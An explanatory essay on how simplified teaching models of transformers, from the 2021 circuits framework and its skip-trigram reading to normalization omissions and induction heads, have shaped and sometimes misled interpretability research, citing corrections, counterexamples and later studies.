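# How simplified teaching models of transformers have misled AI safety researchers

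## What the simplified models leave out, and why

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the billions of internal numbers, called weights, and nobody knows in advance what computations those weights will carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the weights to work out these computations and explain them in a way a person can follow. Many do this for AI safety, because understanding how a model arrives at a harmful output might help them catch problems that tests of its behaviour miss.

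Full-size transformers are hard to study directly, so newcomers usually start from a simplified description or a tiny network that lacks some of the usual parts. The term "teaching model" covers both. Much of the teaching goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They hoped that reverse engineering would help explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. They began with the simplest networks they could and were open about most of what they left out, but what readers later did with the simplified picture varies a good deal from one omitted part to another.

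### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, makes a convenient example, because its dimensions are modest and interpretability researchers still use it.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list (50,257 entries for GPT-2). A leading space counts as part of a token, so " Claire" in the middle of a sentence is one token, while "Claire" at the start of a text becomes two, "Cl" and "aire". A lookup table, the embedding matrix W_E, then turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers.

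That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The body of the network is a stack of blocks, 12 in GPT-2 small and 96 in GPT-3, and each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer computes an output from the residual stream and adds it to the stream instead of overwriting what was there.

Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, and no other part of the network does this. A layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel (12 in GPT-2 small). Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v for that position. To decide how much position i should take from an earlier position j, the head computes a score

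s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of the query vector, here 64. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The sum runs over every position m up to and including i, since the head has no access to later text. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. Because the weights sum to one, raising the score for one position lowers the weights on all the others, and the head cannot give every position zero weight.

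An MLP layer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = W_out g(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The first matrix expands the vector to 3,072 entries, four times the width of the residual stream. The nonlinear function g acts on each of these entries, which are the layer's neurons, and the second matrix returns the vector to 768 entries. The b terms are biases, constants that the layer adds regardless of the input. An attention layer has about 4 × 768² weights in its four matrices and an MLP layer has about 8 × 768² in its two, so the MLP layers contain about two thirds of the parameters, excluding embeddings.

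Before either kind of layer uses the residual stream, a normalization step rescales it. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, describe this step as an essential component of virtually all transformer language models. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a vector x with H entries, it is

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ = (1/H) Σ x_h is the mean of the entries and σ² = (1/H) Σ (x_h − μ)² is their variance. The vectors γ and β come from training, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean and the bias:

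RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((1/H) Σ x_h² + ε)

Most of this causes no problems for interpretability researchers. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that the mean subtraction, γ and β can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, after which either form of normalization amounts to dividing the vector by a single number.

The division causes the difficulty, because it makes the effect of any one component depend on what all the others have added. If a residual stream has only two entries, (3, 4), RMSNorm with γ = 1 divides it by 3.54 and gives (0.85, 1.13). If another layer then adds (0, 8), the stream becomes (3, 12), the divisor grows to 8.75, and the output becomes (0.34, 1.37). The first entry in the stream is still 3, but the next layer receives less than half as much of it as before.

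The score formula also doesn't depend on where two tokens are in the text, so the architecture has to supply position some other way. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding, which puts position in the residual stream, where every layer can use it. Other designs keep position out of the residual stream. Some add a position vector only when a head computes queries and keys, rotary embeddings rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi adjusts the attention scores directly.

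Many models also place a special start token, called BOS for "beginning of sequence", before the text. This token is useful because an attention head's weights must sum to one even when the head has no relevant information to retrieve. In that case, the head tends to put most of its weight on the first position.

The model applies one more normalization after the last block. The unembedding matrix W_U then turns the residual stream vector into one score for each of the 50,257 possible next tokens. These scores are the logits, and a final softmax converts them to probabilities.

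### What the equations drop, and the reasons

Elhage and colleagues wanted a form of the transformer in which a person could study one piece at a time. For a network with a single attention layer and no MLP layer they arrived at an equation that, written out for position i, is

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W^h_OV W_E t_j

Here t_i indicates which token is at position i, and W^h_OV is the product of head h's output and value matrices. The term before the plus sign is a table of which token tends to follow which. Each remaining term gives one earlier token's effect on the prediction through one head. Elhage and colleagues maintain that one can reason about each path independently and add up the results. The approach is attractive because of this additivity, and every omission from the model helps make it possible.

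"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls its largest omission, the MLP layers, "a very dramatic simplification". The researchers concentrated on attention heads because earlier work on image-recognition networks had not dealt with anything like them, and because studying the heads alone allowed a more elegant treatment. They had also tried to understand MLP neurons and made much less progress. The nonlinear function g prevents an MLP layer from being expanded into separate paths, so understanding the layer requires some account of what its individual neurons represent, and most of them proved hard to interpret. The paper calls this a major weakness and notes that, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers, its method could explain less than the one third of a normal model's parameters that lie outside the MLPs. In a February 2023 update, Chris Olah, who led the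 project, still listed it as the paper's biggest weakness.

Elhage and colleagues describe the remaining changes to the architecture as "more superficial". For biases this is fair algebraically, because appending a constant 1 to every vector turns a bias into one more column of the weight matrix. In an attention-only network, the biases mostly combine into a constant that the model adds to the logits, but that constant can be large. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, shows this for GPT-2 small in the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for his software library TransformerLens. Once he folds the final LayerNorm's β into the output, the bias is 2.90 for " John" and 1.60 for " Mary", which makes John 3.7 times as likely, other things being equal. The gap is about a third of the effect of a well-known circuit (a group of cooperating heads) that picks the right name in sentences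 such as "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle of milk to". A researcher who forgot the constant would misjudge how much of the model's preference the circuit explains.

Normalization is where "superficial" deserves more suspicion. The authors left it out because it adds a good deal of complexity to the equations, and because "up to a variable scaling" it merges into adjacent weights. They also expected that one could replace LayerNorm with batch normalization, a related technique that uses fixed averages once training is over and is therefore linear. Everything hangs on the variable scaling. With the final normalization restored, the one-layer equation has the form

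logits_i = (1/σ_i) × [ the same sum of paths ] + a constant

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the residual stream at position i. It is a single number, but it changes from token to token, and every path in the brackets helps to determine it. The paths still add up. What no longer holds is that each makes its contribution regardless of the rest.

Elhage and colleagues knew this and discuss it in an appendix on handling layer normalization. They treat the scale as a variable reweighting of the paths that pass through a given normalization step, and they note that this makes paths through different sets of layers harder to compare. The appendix also states that the small networks they trained did have LayerNorm, at every point where a layer takes its input from the residual stream, although the equations omit it. Their observations of attention heads in a running network therefore describe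 a transformer with normalization, while the tables they multiplied out from the weights describe the simplified one. For the first attention layer, they could account for normalization exactly by normalizing each row of the embedding table once, because that layer receives only token embeddings.

This shortcut depends on how the networks handled position, which the equations also omit. The stated reason for the omission is that several competing methods existed and any of them would clutter the mathematics. The trained networks used sinusoidal position vectors only when computing queries and keys, so the first layer's input was the same for a given token at every position. GPT-2 adds position to the embedding, so the shortcut would be an approximation there.

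The paper does not discuss the start token as a simplification. It mentions the token in an aside about induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. According to the paper, a head that finds no match attends to the first token, "a special token placed at the start", and does nothing. Elsewhere the paper scales its attention diagrams by the size of the value vectors, because heads attend to certain tokens by default and move little information from them. The trained networks therefore had a start token, and the authors had noticed its role, but a reader who works only from the equations will not learn about it.

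The equation also treats the attention weights as given, which is more a way of looking at the network than a missing part. To justify this, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests running the model twice, recording the weights on the first run and holding them fixed on the second, so that the logits become a linear function of the tokens. That is correct for the text in question. But the softmax makes each weight depend on every token the head can attend to, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Reading the network as a list of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "A earlier, B now, so C is more likely next", leaves out this dependence.

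### How the simplified picture reached safety researchers

The paper came with companion videos and exercises. The videos are informal talks that Anthropic's researchers recorded for colleagues elsewhere. On the Transformer Circuits Thread page *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the researchers ask viewers to take everything with "a big grain of salt" and warn that "errors are very possible". The paper has since superseded the first couple of recordings. In the exercises, also from the Transformer Circuits Thread, students write out the matrices of attention heads by hand, first for a pair of heads that together look two tokens back and then for two versions of an induction head. The stated purpose is to understand the mechanism down to individual parameters without blurring over confusions. The exercises give position a prominent role but omit MLP layers and normalization, so a student can finish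 every problem without learning that a real head receives a rescaled input.

Nanda later recorded himself reading the paper aloud with commentary for three hours, in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the introduction, he calls the paper the coolest he has worked on and also "very long and dense and at times confusing", and promises to say which parts he thinks do not replicate. University course notes by Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), *Formulation*, present the framework to a class on interpretability and tell students they can "lightly ignore the layer norm when building intuition". The notes justify this by saying that one can fold the learned scale (γ) and bias (β) into the next linear layer. That is true, but the division by σ remains, and it is the only part that causes trouble. A student who accepts this reasoning will probably conclude that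 normalization only affects how the weights are written down.

Some routes into the field do teach the missing parts. ARENA, a training programme for aspiring technical AI safety researchers, has its students code GPT-2 from scratch, which requires writing the normalization, the position embeddings and the MLP layers. They move on to induction heads only after that, and the course provider BlueDot Impact lists the same sequence in *Unit 2*. The ARENA exercises use TransformerLens, which Nanda created after he left Anthropic and found the open-source tools for looking inside models frustratingly poor. According to the project's own description, TransformerLens now loads more than 9,000 models. It also includes 12 tiny language models of one to four layers, some of them attention-only, that Nanda trained in imitation of those in the 2021 framework paper.

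The TransformerLens documentation describes the omissions more directly than the lecture notes do. In the demo notebook, Nanda writes that LayerNorm "actually changes the functional form of the model" and that nobody can factor the normalizing step out. However, he puts this under the heading "For the Curious" and says that users don't need it to use the library. The warning about the start token is more prominent. The library adds one by default, even to models such as GPT-2 that never saw it in that role during training, because attention heads otherwise rest on the first real word and interfere with it. On a single test sentence that begins with a name, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name is 6.75 higher than for the wrong one with a start token, and 2.78 higher without. Nanda adds that the tiny models will probably break without the token. TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer.py* (2026)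 keeps the default, with a note that off-by-one position errors usually come from it.

TransformerLens changed how it handles LayerNorm this year. Older versions folded γ and β into the neighbouring weights whenever a user loaded a model. In the new release, the recommended loader leaves the original weights unchanged, and users who want folding must request it with a separate command (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). This affects direct logit attribution, a method that credits a component with the part of a logit its output supplies directly, while holding the normalization scale fixed. According to the current documentation, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the method gives "different (wrong) attributions" on unfolded weights. In both versions, folding removes every part of LayerNorm except the division by σ.

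### When a simplification is to blame

An omission from a simplified model did not necessarily cause a researcher's later mistake. Four kinds of evidence can link the two, and they support quite different conclusions.

- An authors' correction: the people who published a claim state publicly that it was wrong, and usually say what should replace it.
- A refutation by others: different researchers test the claim and find that it fails. The original authors may or may not agree.
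- A measured error in a method: somebody works out how far the method's answers depart from a better reference, on particular models and texts.
- A reported misreading: a teacher, a researcher or a commenter says that people drew a wrong conclusion from a text that was itself correct.

A measured error can be large even if it never led anyone to publish a false result. A reported misreading shows that some people were confused, but seldom how many, or whether the confusion changed any research. Corrections and refutations are stronger evidence because they concern definite claims, but they still don't establish what caused the mistake.

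A simple test for that last question is whether the researchers would have made the error if they had kept the omitted part in view. The 2021 paper contains a good test case. Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head draws on each first-layer head by multiplying the relevant matrices and taking the Frobenius norm of the product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To save time, their software library reordered the matrices before multiplying. Reordering preserves some quantities, such as the trace, which is always the same for AB and BA, but it can change the Frobenius norm, since AB can be nonzero when BA is zero. The resulting diagram showed the second layer drawing on just one first-layer head. The paper's page now carries a correction by Olah with a new diagram, in which two of the induction heads also rely on another head, which attends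 to the last several tokens.

In this correction to the founding text of the field's teaching, the authors revised a claim that had made the small network look tidier than it was. The simplification did not cause the error, because the bug would have produced the same kind of wrong number in a network with MLP layers and with normalization written into every equation.

In other cases, the simplified model is only partly to blame. Suppose someone in late 2026 follows an older tutorial, loads GPT-2 with the new TransformerLens loader, and runs direct logit attribution on unfolded weights. The immediate cause of the wrong numbers is a changed software default, but a user who had learned to ignore LayerNorm's γ and β would not think to check whether they had been folded into the weights.

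## Reading an attention layer as a table of three-token rules

In the 2021 equation for a network with a single attention layer, each earlier token adds its own term to the logits, but the softmax makes the effect of each term depend on the other tokens in the text. Elhage and colleagues read these terms as rules about three tokens, namely an earlier one, the current one and the next. They claimed that one can understand such a network as a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone, plus a skip-trigram model for each attention head, and that a researcher can look up the rules in the weights. Because each rule's effect depends on the rest of the text, the claim is mathematically false, though as a rough description it fits some heads well and others badly.

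### Two tables for each head

Without normalization and position, the residual stream that a first-layer head receives at position i is simply the embedding of the token there, W_E t_i. The formula for the attention score then becomes

s_ij = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) t_j / √d

The product in brackets is the QK matrix, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Since t_i and t_j only pick out a row and a column, the entry in row B and column A gives the score (before the division by √d) when the current token is B and the earlier token is A. The same substitution on the output side gives the OV matrix:

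W_U W_O W_V W_E

Its entry in row C and column A is the amount the head adds to the logit of C if it puts all its attention on A.

A skip-trigram combines one entry from the QK matrix with one from the OV matrix. An example is the rule that "mind" is more likely to come after "in" if "keep" appeared earlier. To check whether a head has this rule, a researcher looks up how strongly "in" attends to "keep" in the QK matrix, and how much attending to "keep" raises the logit of "mind" in the OV matrix. If both entries are large, the head has the rule.

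With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest ones. They found, for instance, that when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text and the current token was "K", "nes" became more likely to come next, as in "Knesset". Most heads mainly copied, meaning that they tended to make the tokens they attended to more likely. By a measure based on eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in one network did this.

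The tables also explained some odd mistakes. The OV matrix has no access to the current token, so a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many of these "bugs" and presented them as an early case of explaining a model's failures from its weights. This was a success for the simplified picture, but the bugs also show that a single head can't hold an arbitrary table of three-token rules.

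The softmax also makes a head more flexible than such a table. Elhage and colleagues correctly note in a footnote that the attention pattern is "a function of all possible source tokens" up to the current one, and that once the amount of attention to a source token is fixed, the effect on the output depends on that token alone. But in the main text they still write that "we can simply read off skip-trigrams from the joint OV and QK matrices", even though the entries in those matrices are scores that the softmax has yet to turn into attention.

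For example, suppose a head attending from "in" gives "keep" a score of 4 and each of the nine other tokens in view a score of 0. The softmax puts 86% of the attention on "keep". If a token with a score of 7 replaces one of the nine, the share for "keep" drops to 5%. The boost to "mind" shrinks by a factor of 18, even though the table entries for "keep", "in" and "mind" haven't changed.

### Four strings that no list of rules can fit

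In early 2023 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an objection. He and at least some other readers had taken the skip-trigram statement as a mathematical claim, and he gave a counterexample with only four possible texts:

- ACQT
- ADQF
- BCQF
- BDQT

The task is to predict the fourth letter from the first three. The fourth letter is T if it comes after both A and C or both B and D, and F otherwise. Knowing only one of the earlier letters doesn't help, because T and F are still equally likely.

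A sum of skip-trigrams can't solve this. Let z be the logit of T minus the logit of F. The current token is always Q, so the bigram part contributes the same amount to all four strings. Each of the first two letters then adds a fixed amount of its own. Write b for the value of z when the letters are B and D, a for the change in z when A replaces B, and c for the change when C replaces D. Correct predictions require:

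- for AC, a + c + b > 0
- for BD, b > 0
- for AD, a + b < 0
- for BC, c + b < 0

Adding the conditions for AC and BD gives a + c + 2b > 0. Adding those for AD and BC gives a + c + 2b < 0. No numbers satisfy both, and a sum of rules can at best give T and F equal chances. The proof holds even if the rules can depend on each letter's position.

A network with one attention layer and two heads solves the task completely. These are the scores that Shlegeris gave the heads when they attend from Q, with the letter that each head then makes more likely:

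| Earlier token | Score, head 1 | Head 1 raises | Score, head 2 | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

If the text starts with B, head 1 puts all its attention there and adds nothing. If the text starts with A, head 1 attends to the second letter and correctly raises T if that letter is C and F if it is D. Head 2 handles texts that start with B in the same way. The scores are huge only for clarity, and ±10 would work almost as well.

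Searching these two heads for skip-trigrams would be badly misleading. Attending to C raises the logit for T in head 1 and for F in head 2, and attending to D does the reverse, so the rules appear to cancel. A and B decide the answer, but neither would appear as a rule because attending to them changes no logit.

Rules about four tokens would solve this task. But Shlegeris argues that for rules of any fixed length, one can construct a similar task that they can't solve but a one-layer network can, because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the scores.

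Together with the bigram table, the two matrices still determine the network's output exactly, as long as the formula keeps the softmax. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the same decomposition, softmax included, to prove how well one-layer networks name the largest token in their input. A head can do this by giving larger tokens higher scores and copying what it attends to. The tables then contain the rule "5 earlier, so 5 next", but it only takes effect if the text contains no larger token.

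### What the authors replied

Olah welcomed the example and described the behaviour as competition between skip-trigrams. He compared it to proteins that bind to one another with different strengths. A protein with a high affinity can block another from binding, but both still have an affinity. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but he admitted he hadn't realized that competition could produce behaviour like this. He also thought Shlegeris had read a stronger claim into the paper than was intended. He said that "independent skip-trigram models" meant that the heads were independent of one another, not that the rules within a head were.

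That reasonably explains the one phrase, but other passages are harder to explain this way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they understood the one-layer network as one might understand "the weights of a giant linear regression", and that "there's no longer any algorithmic mystery". In a linear regression, an input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs, but in an attention layer the softmax makes it depend on them. A few lines later they hedged, calling a single attention layer "mostly" a generalized linear model. A careful reader could have found the correct explanation in the paper, but its summary statements suggested the wrong one.

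Olah said a clarification was on his to-do list and would link to the example. As of July 2026, the paper's page has the corrected diagram of how heads interact, but no note about skip-trigrams.

Explaining a score in Shlegeris's two heads requires looking at the other scores and at which tokens occur together. He therefore doubted any attempt to understand a network without reference to the texts it receives. He imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. In a Python file, the same head might put all its attention on Python keywords, which add nothing to its output, so it would have no effect there. Its skip-trigrams would still make it look active everywhere. Shlegeris did not claim that real models do this, but he was unwilling to assume they don't.

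Olah agreed that researchers should use the data, but worried more about the opposite mistake. He wants to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike its training data, and he can't learn that from an explanation that holds only for familiar text. Early in his time at Anthropic, he had studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions. He began to form a partial explanation, but it failed when he went back to ordinary text, where the same components mostly did other things. In the protein comparison, he would rather have the full table of affinities than a list of which proteins block which in practice.

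The four-string example supports both of them to some extent. The rule "T after AC or BD, otherwise F" describes everything the network does on its own data, but not what it does on the text ABCQ. The scores show that on ABCQ, head 1 attends to B, head 2 attends to A, neither adds anything, and the network favors neither T nor F. So a reader can use the tables to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs, as Olah hoped, but only by running the scores through the softmax. And without knowing the data, nobody could have guessed which of the many possible competitions for attention the network relies on.

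### How closely trained networks fit the description

A constructed counterexample doesn't show what training produces. Participants in Redwood Research's REMIX programme investigated this in one-layer language models. Shlegeris summarized their results by saying that such a model is "somewhat but not excellently" described as a set of bigrams and skip-trigrams. He gave no figures and said he had no idea whether the approximation was useful in practice.

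Nanda thought it clear that one-layer models do more than apply skip-trigrams, though he was unsure how much this would matter. He suggested that one rule may stop another from firing, that a rule may weaken with distance, and that repetition probably matters too. A rule can look the same in the table whether or not the head roughly counts copies of a token. Suppose only token A and the start token, which heads tend to attend to by default, receive noticeable attention. If A scores 10 and the start token 0, one A already takes practically all the attention, and further copies change almost nothing. If A scores 0 and the start token 5, one copy gets 0.7% of the attention, two get 1.3% and three get 2%, so the head roughly counts them.

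Some evidence now comes from trained networks. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny networks on sequences such as "John Mary John", after which the correct answer is the name that occurs only once. The vocabulary's six names allowed 60 different sequences. A network with one layer and one head recognized that the answer was one of the two names, but chose between them no better than chance. A one-layer network with two heads was always right. Adhikari credits Shlegeris and presents the result as a similar demonstration that a one-layer network can do more than implement skip-grams.

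The result is somewhat weaker than that, because rules can solve the task if they take position into account, though not if they ignore it. One set of rules that works is this: add 2 to a name's logit if it comes first or second, and subtract 3 if it comes third. The name that occurs once then gets 2, the repeated name −1 and all others 0. In the trained network, one head attended to the first two names in every case, while the other shifted its attention between them depending on which name came third. In a one-layer network, the score of the first name can't depend on the third, so the shift must come from competition in the softmax.

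For a full language model, the best evidence comes from *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* by Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few reusable directions called features. They then tried to predict when each feature would be active from skip-gram rules, which have the same form as skip-trigrams except that features of the text can take the place of single tokens. For example, one feature in the first layer was active when "If" came earlier and "then" was the current token.

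About 100 rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that didn't activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues also looked for what they call absence rules, in which one token draws attention away from another and suppresses its effect. An earlier mention of a Canadian city might make "English" likely after "speaks", unless the city is Montreal. They found such rules for over a quarter of the features in the first layer, and over a third of the skip-gram features had at least one distractor of this kind. They also isolated a few counting rules, where the outcome depends on which of two patterns occurs more often. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at texts that activate it, so they can easily miss absence rules, which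 show up in texts where the feature doesn't activate.

Skip-trigrams are a reasonable first approximation for many heads in GPT-2 small, especially early ones, but competition is common enough that a list of rules without it will often be wrong.

### A toy model of attention head superposition

A few months after the exchange with Shlegeris, Adam Jermyn, Olah and Tom Henighan proposed in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2023 that attention heads do something analogous to superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. The Anthropic team soon had to revise the result.

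They trained small one-layer networks on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually frequent. The rules all shared the same earlier token. For instance, if 0 appeared earlier, a current token of 1 meant the next was likely to be 4, and a current token of 2 meant it was likely to be 5. A single head can't implement both rules in the obvious way, because the information it copies when it attends to 0 is the same whether the current token is 1 or 2. They called such rules "OV-incoherent". When there were more of these rules than heads, the networks spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as superposition and advised caution about studying any head in isolation.

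In July, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) that they had not understood the algorithm at the time. Two heads are enough for a large number of these rules, with no error at all:

- Head 0 attends from the current token to itself and raises the answer that would be right if a 0 had occurred earlier. From 1 it raises 4, and from 2 it raises 5.
- Head 1 attends to the 0 if there is one, and adds nothing. If there is none, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what head 0 added.

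Together, the two heads produce head 0's answer if the text contains a 0. Otherwise, their outputs cancel. Trained networks mix the two roles, and each head handles a subset of the rules. The team was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

One critic later speculated that the researchers had gone wrong because they still thought of a one-layer network as a set of skip-trigrams. This is plausible, since head 1 works only because 0 outcompetes the current token for attention, and someone who counts one rule per head will not think of that. But the researchers never gave this explanation. Their May note also calls skip-trigrams a restricted definition, and Olah, who signed both notes, had talked with Shlegeris about tokens competing for attention months before. If the researchers were still thinking in skip-trigrams, they were doing so despite an explicit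 correction.

Other researchers then tried to construct a better example, a task in which the network had to identify which pair of four signal tokens occurred in the text. Of the two trained heads, one attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the other used the reverse order. If the first head attended to 3, the text therefore contained no 2. The researchers presented this as superposition driven by competition. The same critic pointed out that one head could solve the task with plain additive rules. It attends equally to all signal tokens, and each of them adds 2 points to every pair that contains it, or 3 if the pair is that token twice. When 1 and 2 occur, the pair (1, 2) gets 4 points and no other pair gets more than 3. One of the researchers agreed that this works and that they had used the term "superposition" loosely. The trained network had still relied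 on competition, although the task didn't require it.

The May data has stayed in use longer than the original interpretation. *Gated Attention Blocks* presents a method for removing attention head superposition and tests it on OV-incoherent skip-trigrams generated the same way as the May data. It reports that the method assigns each representation to a single modified head. The July note makes it doubtful that success on this data shows that a method removes superposition, since the data may never have produced any.

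Anthropic has since moved to different evidence. A later toy model on the Transformer Circuits Thread replaces skip-trigrams with five "attentional features", each with random sparse attention patterns, which a network with fewer heads has to imitate. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied a real 18-layer transformer. They trained a replacement for its attention layers in which each of 100,000 features could draw on any combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They treat this as moderate evidence for superposition. The result does show that the useful units are often spread over several heads. But a pair of heads that implement a condition together, as in the July solution, would probably also do badly under this restriction, so the comparison can't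 show how much of the spread is superposition in the strict sense.

### Why a head attends where it does

Anthropic's later attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model lead to a particular output, hold the attention pattern fixed, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the answer "B" came from the "B" in the list of options. It could not explain the more interesting part, why the model attended to "B" instead of "A" or "C", because the attention pattern was held fixed.

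Their remedy is to analyze the QK matrix again, using features in place of tokens. This splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current position and one at the earlier one. In the multiple-choice case, the relevant heads responded to a feature that marks a correct answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to another option.

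The method explains the heads' attention scores before the softmax. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the attention pattern "involves competition between the attention scores at multiple context positions", and that explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it ignored the others. They can find such inhibitory effects by hand but have no automatic way to identify the important ones. This tool for production models has the same gap that Shlegeris pointed out in the one-layer network.

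Jermyn and colleagues also say the core remaining problem is how attention patterns form. They tried to rebuild the patterns of real heads from simple pairs of query and key features, but could not get a close match with a reasonably small number of active features. The abstract of *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still starts from the premise that "we lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token".

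Researchers who work on attention in detail thus take the correction into account. Adhikari credits Shlegeris for it, and Friedman and colleagues add rules for competition. At least one introduction omits it: *Circuits are all you need (or how to look inside transformers)*, a blog walkthrough of the 2021 paper (online in August 2026). The walkthrough teaches skip-trigrams and the "keep in bay" bug, and says that the QK and OV circuits "operate independently". It gives the softmax formula and notes that softmax is the only nonlinear step in an attention-only transformer, but doesn't mention that softmax makes the rules compete.

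## From two-layer attention-only models to claims about large ones

In a one-layer network, the score that an attention head gives an earlier token depends only on that token, the current token and perhaps their positions. A second layer lets the score also depend on what came just before the earlier token, and trained networks use this to repeat sequences that have already occurred in the text. Elhage and colleagues used the term "induction heads" for the heads that do this. In 2021 they wrote that these heads seemed to be a "central driver" of in-context learning in language models of any size. Their account of the mechanism has held up well, but their claim about large models has held up only in part.

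### How two heads repeat a sequence

Suppose a two-layer attention-only network is given "red fox ran red", where each word is one token. If the text repeats, the next word is "fox", and two attention heads are enough to predict it.

One of them is a previous-token head in the first layer. At every position, it attends to the position just before and copies information about the token there. After this layer, the residual stream at position j is roughly

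x_j = e_j + M e_{j−1}

where e_j is the embedding of the token at j, and M is the product of the head's output and value matrices. The stream at "fox" now holds information about "fox" and, in a different set of directions, about "red".

The induction head is in the second layer. It computes its keys from the M e_{j−1} part, so each key describes the token before its own position, while the query describes the current token as usual. Leaving out normalization, the score is about

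s_ij ≈ e_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K M e_{j−1} / √d

In a trained induction head, this is large when the current token is the same as the token just before position j. At the last "red", the head has these options:

| Position | Token | Token that the key describes | Matches "red"? | Token the head would copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | start token | no | red |
| 2 | fox | red | yes | fox |
| 3 | ran | fox | no | ran |
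| 4 | red | ran | no | red |

The head attends mostly to position 2, copies "fox" from there and raises its logit. If the text continues with "fox", the same two heads then predict "ran". The network doesn't need to have seen the phrase in training, because the rule works for any repeated token.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output goes into another head's keys. They checked that the heads attended to the right places in a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help. They also found that the matrices for matching and copying had mostly positive eigenvalues, as they expected of matrices that map tokens to themselves.

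Redwood Research ran a more demanding test on its own two-layer networks. Adam Scherlis described the test in a comment published with Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The researchers replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized rule and measured how much of the head's effect on the loss the rule preserved. The rule for the previous-token head preserved 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact matches and to the first token preserved about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. So even in a two-layer attention-only network, the simple rule misses a substantial part of what the induction head does.

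### The bug in the composition diagram

Because of the reordering bug, the 2021 composition diagram made the network look as simple as the example above. To measure K-composition, the researchers had meant to compute the Frobenius norm

‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖_F

and divide it by the norms of the two heads' own matrices. Here W_Q and W_K belong to the later head and W_O and W_V to the earlier one. With the factors reordered, their library instead computed, for instance, ‖W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ‖_F.

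According to Olah's correction, the wrong number still measured how much the later head builds its query from the same directions into which the earlier head moves information. An induction head has to do this with a previous-token head, because it compares the current token with a copied one. The faulty measure therefore responded strongly to this pair and filtered out other composition, including two induction heads' reliance on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head matters as much in the corrected diagram as in the original.

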